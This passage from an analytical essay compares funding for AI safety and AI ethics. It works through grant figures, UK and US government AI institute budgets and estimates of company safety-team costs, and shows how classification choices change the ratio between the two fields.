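Granted AI, a website on grants, expected each project to receive about $750,000 to $3 million and last up to a year. A fairness project received at most $1 million over up to three years, so a safety paper from this programme could well cost three times as much as a fairness paper. There may be nothing to count yet, though, because GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

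*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that UK Research and Innovation's £117 million for doctoral centres was meant to support at least 500 students. That is at most £234,000 per student. If the money were split equally among the seven or so priority areas, responsible and trustworthy AI would get about £17 million, or roughly £4 million a year over a four-year doctorate, and safety and ethics would share that amount. The real split could be quite different, since applicants proposed the subjects of their own centres.

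### Estimates of academic safety work

Two writers have tried to estimate the academic contribution to AI safety as a whole. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimates what share of their work would help to control a very advanced system:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research on making systems more capable, and S is the share on the safety of present systems. CS is the part of capabilities research that also improves present safety, and SL is the part of present safety work that will still help with far more advanced AI.

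As an invented example, if C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 20%, the relevant share is 1.3%, or about 1,200 of 90,000 researchers. Leech's 80% discount then leaves the equivalent of about 230 people. For comparison, a 2019 review that Leech cites covered about 110 safety researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism.

SL multiplies both terms, so cutting it from 20% to 2% reduces the result from 230 people to 23. Critics also disagree most about SL. One reader replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that research with other aims will rarely solve its core problems. Another compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals.

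Even if Leech is right, the model's result isn't a funding total, because its 80% discount reflects how useful the research is. A robustness grant costs the same whether or not it helps with advanced AI, so a funding count has to include the grant in full or leave it out.

McAleese did estimate a sum for a much narrower category, research on AI safety itself that is not funded by donors linked to effective altruism, whose grants are already in the philanthropic total. The estimate ranges from $220,000 a year, counting only academics linked to effective altruism, to $64 million with other academics included. McAleese believes that foundation grants fund most academic safety groups, so the best guess is $1 million, near the bottom of the range. Adding NSF's $10 million brings the 2023 figure to $11 million, or about $8.5 million without Open Philanthropy's share.

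Judging by the paper counts, $1 million seems too low. Silva and Oduro found 160 safety papers in 2023, so $1 million would come to about $6,000 per paper. At that rate, a single NSF safety project would have to produce some 160 papers. Foundations and companies certainly paid for some of the 160, but for the $1 million estimate to be right, they would have had to pay for nearly all of them. The upper estimate of $64 million comes to $400,000 per paper, which looks too high.

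There is no similar estimate for AI ethics. But if ethics papers made up their usual 5% to 7% of conference papers in 2023, there were roughly 540 to 750 of them. If papers in both fields cost the same, AI ethics would have received three to five times as much funding as AI safety that year. The two fields' paper counts became equal two years later.

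## Counting government institutes and company teams

Governments and AI companies also pay their own staff to work on AI risks. Grant lists leave out most of this money, and paper counts include only the work these staff publish.

### What governments budget for AI institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The department expects the later amounts to maintain current operations, but warns that actual spending may differ from its plans. At $1.30 to the pound, the budget is about $86 million for 2025/26 and $78 million a year afterwards.

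In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the institute. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists the sum without saying how many years it was for. Anyone who takes it as a yearly budget will overstate the institute's 2025/26 budget by half and wrongly conclude that the government then cut spending.

The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years.

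Some accounts instead give $55 million, the amount for all of NIST's work on AI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes Congress's instructions to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million goes through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, CAISI could have received less.

Almeida (2026) presents the whole amount as safety money in the headline, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*. Almeida lists CAISI's $10 million separately, but says the other $45 million includes work by the AI Safety Institute, which is CAISI's former name. Using $55 million as CAISI's budget gives a figure 5.5 times the actual one.

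Some of the other $45 million may belong to AI ethics. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, covers bias and privacy as well as security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, praised the framework and gave the two budget figures correctly in a letter asking Congress for more money for NIST. The co-signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which have quite different concerns.

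For fiscal 2027, the White House asked to increase CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, puts the requested total at $27 million. The difference seems to be $947,000 in adjustments to the existing budget, which NIST includes in CAISI's increase and the committee leaves out.

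Congress has not yet decided. In May the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million, part of which would pay for grants on the security of AI chips. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. According to FedScoop, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at a July hearing that the centre needs close to $100 million a year. He had proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrawn it.

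The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists a proposed $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, with no separate line for CAISI. The temporary law now funding the government expires on December 11, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final amounts as unsettled. A count that used the $28 million request for 2027 would be almost twice the final amount if the House figure prevailed.

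The British institute's budget for 2025/26 and CAISI's for fiscal 2026 total about $96 million. The European Union, Canada and Japan also have similar bodies, so a worldwide total would be higher.

### Which field the public money belongs to

The UK institute originally covered some AI ethics topics. Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that it focused mainly on threats such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, but also partly on misinformation and bias. Its stated focus changed in February 2025, when the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would get a new team on criminal misuse.

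It is unclear how much money moved. Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the institute never spent much of its budget on bias.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on bias and discrimination, and work on AI assurance, which checks that organizations adopt AI safely and responsibly. The letter gives no budget for either, and anyone who counts only the institute's spending would miss both. Kyle also wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, so the new name did not remove loss of control from the institute's remit.

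Critics saw a larger change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society. The AI Now Institute (2025) saw the partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. If the critics are right, the budget may no longer count as AI safety funding.

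Most of the security testing counts as AI safety. A test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon concerns misuse of a highly capable system, whatever the tester's motive. The criminal misuse team is harder to classify. It studies, among other things, the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, which doesn't require a highly capable system and harms particular people now, so that work fits AI ethics at least as well as AI safety.

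CAISI's work is more mixed. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for it:

- adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- international conditions that favour US AI
- competition with China
- secure deployment of US AI
- protection of US AI from adversaries

Only the last two areas are clearly about security. If we assume each area received an equal share, about $4 million of the $10 million would count as AI safety.

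The requested increase would change the mix. The House Science Committee says $11 million of it would go to evaluating AI systems' capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats, which is mostly AI safety. Another $5 million is for researching frontier models and publishing evaluations of them, to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". Testing whether a model treats political views fairly is arguably bias research, so a consistent count might have to put some of that money under ethics.

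For consistency, if a security agency's tests for misuse count as AI safety, then a regulator's work on discriminatory software should count as AI ethics. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces laws against job discrimination, which apply when an employer uses software to screen applicants. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* shows that the same bill funds both the commission and NIST.

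Regulators, including privacy regulators, rarely budget for AI separately, so anyone counting their AI spending has to guess what share of the total it makes up. If a regulator with a budget of $400 million a year spent 2.5% of it on cases involving AI, that would be $10 million, as much as CAISI's whole appropriation. At 0.5%, it would be $2 million.

Some public money for AI safety is also not labelled as such. Kyle names several other British bodies that work with the institute, including the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. Counting regulators' AI work but not these bodies' work would bias the comparison toward ethics.

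### McAleese's estimate for companies

Companies seldom publish what a safety team costs. McAleese therefore estimated what it would cost to run the teams as nonprofits:

yearly cost = team size × median gross salary × 2

The factor of two accounts for costs other than salaries. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30%, and offices, travel and computing add more. McAleese checked the factor against the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research.

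| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15M |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20M |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32M |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5M |

The combined estimate is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The midpoints of the headcount ranges total 60 people, and multiplying by the costs per person gives about $31 million, close to McAleese's result. Twice Anthropic's median salary is $720,000, not $600,000, and correcting this small inconsistency adds about $3 million.

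The factor of two matters more. The 60 people would earn about $16.6 million in salaries. The total would be $27 million using the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ratio of total costs to salaries, or $55 million using Redwood's. The costs per person at least look plausible. CAISI's requested increase of about $16 million would support 34 new positions, or roughly $470,000 each, though not all of that is for staff.

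Most of the other inputs are out of date. The estimate describes 2023, when McAleese put Anthropic's whole staff at 164, and the company has grown many times larger since. Salaries have probably changed too. The estimate covers only four companies, leaving out other large AI developers such as Meta and Microsoft. The team sizes were guesses even then. At $600,000 per person, each additional 100 safety researchers add $60 million, so a current headcount would improve the estimate more than any other input.

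Computing could affect the total almost as much. McAleese thinks the estimate is probably too low because companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. If each of the 60 people used an extra $500,000 of computing a year, the total would nearly double, to $62 million. If a company runs safety experiments on machines it already owns, whoever makes the estimate has to decide whether to count a share of the purchase price or only the electricity.

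Two grant programmes need to be counted separately. In late 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million for outside safety researchers, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced another $10 million. This money left the companies, so it isn't part of the cost of their teams, and some of it may already be in a count of university funding.

### Work with two purposes

McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback and treats it as a contribution to AI safety. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. The method grew out of research on making AI follow human intentions. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and developers use it to reduce insults and stereotypes in their answers.

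Suppose, using invented figures, that the companies employ 200 people on this kind of training at $600,000 each. The total would be $120 million, almost four times McAleese's total for all safety work. An analyst could count this spending as AI safety because the method makes models follow instructions, count it as AI ethics because it reduces discriminatory output, or leave it out as ordinary product development.

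A more careful rule would count only what the companies spend beyond what the product needs. If they would employ 180 of the 200 people anyway, the remaining 20 cost $12 million. This rule is suited to measuring how much a company contributes to either field, but an outsider can't observe what the company would otherwise have done. Counting people by job title is less accurate but much easier to repeat.

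### Responsible-AI and trust-and-safety teams

Companies also employ responsible-AI teams, which usually test products for unfair treatment and review their effects on privacy, and trust-and-safety teams, which usually deal with abuse. McAleese left these teams out, but the same formula works for them. A hundred responsible-AI staff would cost $60 million at $600,000 each, or $30 million at $300,000 each.

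Trust-and-safety work is the hardest to include. Much of it deals with social media posts, which are harms from AI only if an AI system produced or recommended them. Staff who work on chatbots may split their time between harassment and requests for help with weapons, and the second task is AI safety. Including the whole department would greatly overstate AI ethics funding.

Counting by name is misleading here, as it was for the British institute. When a company closes a responsible-AI team and moves its members into product teams, a count by team name shows a cut even if they continue the same work. A headcount therefore has to track people as well as teams to distinguish these transfers from dismissals, which are real cuts.

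The table shows how much counting each kind of spending could change the ratio. The starting ratio is 5 to 1, based on the foundation figures for 2025 of about $500 million for AI safety and $100 million for AI ethics.

| Spending added | Amount | Ratio if all of it is safety | Ratio if all of it is ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute and CAISI | $96M | 6 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Company safety teams, 2023 estimate | $32M | 5.3 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
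| Training from human feedback, 200 people (invented) | $120M | 6.2 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Responsible-AI teams, 100 people (invented) | $60M | 5.6 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |

Money assigned to ethics changes the ratio more than money assigned to safety, because the ethics total is smaller. Some assignments are hard to defend, such as putting the safety teams under ethics, but reasonable choices can still produce very different ratios. Counting the first three rows as safety and leaving out the responsible-AI teams gives 7.5 to 1. Leaving out the government institutes, counting the company safety teams as safety and putting the last two rows under ethics gives 1.9 to 1.

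The second result could change a lot in either direction, depending on actual headcounts. If there are about 1,300 trust-and-safety staff at $200,000 each, and all their work counts as AI ethics, the two fields would be equally funded. If no trust-and-safety staff count, and company safety teams have grown to 600 people at $600,000 each, AI safety leads by about 3 to 1.
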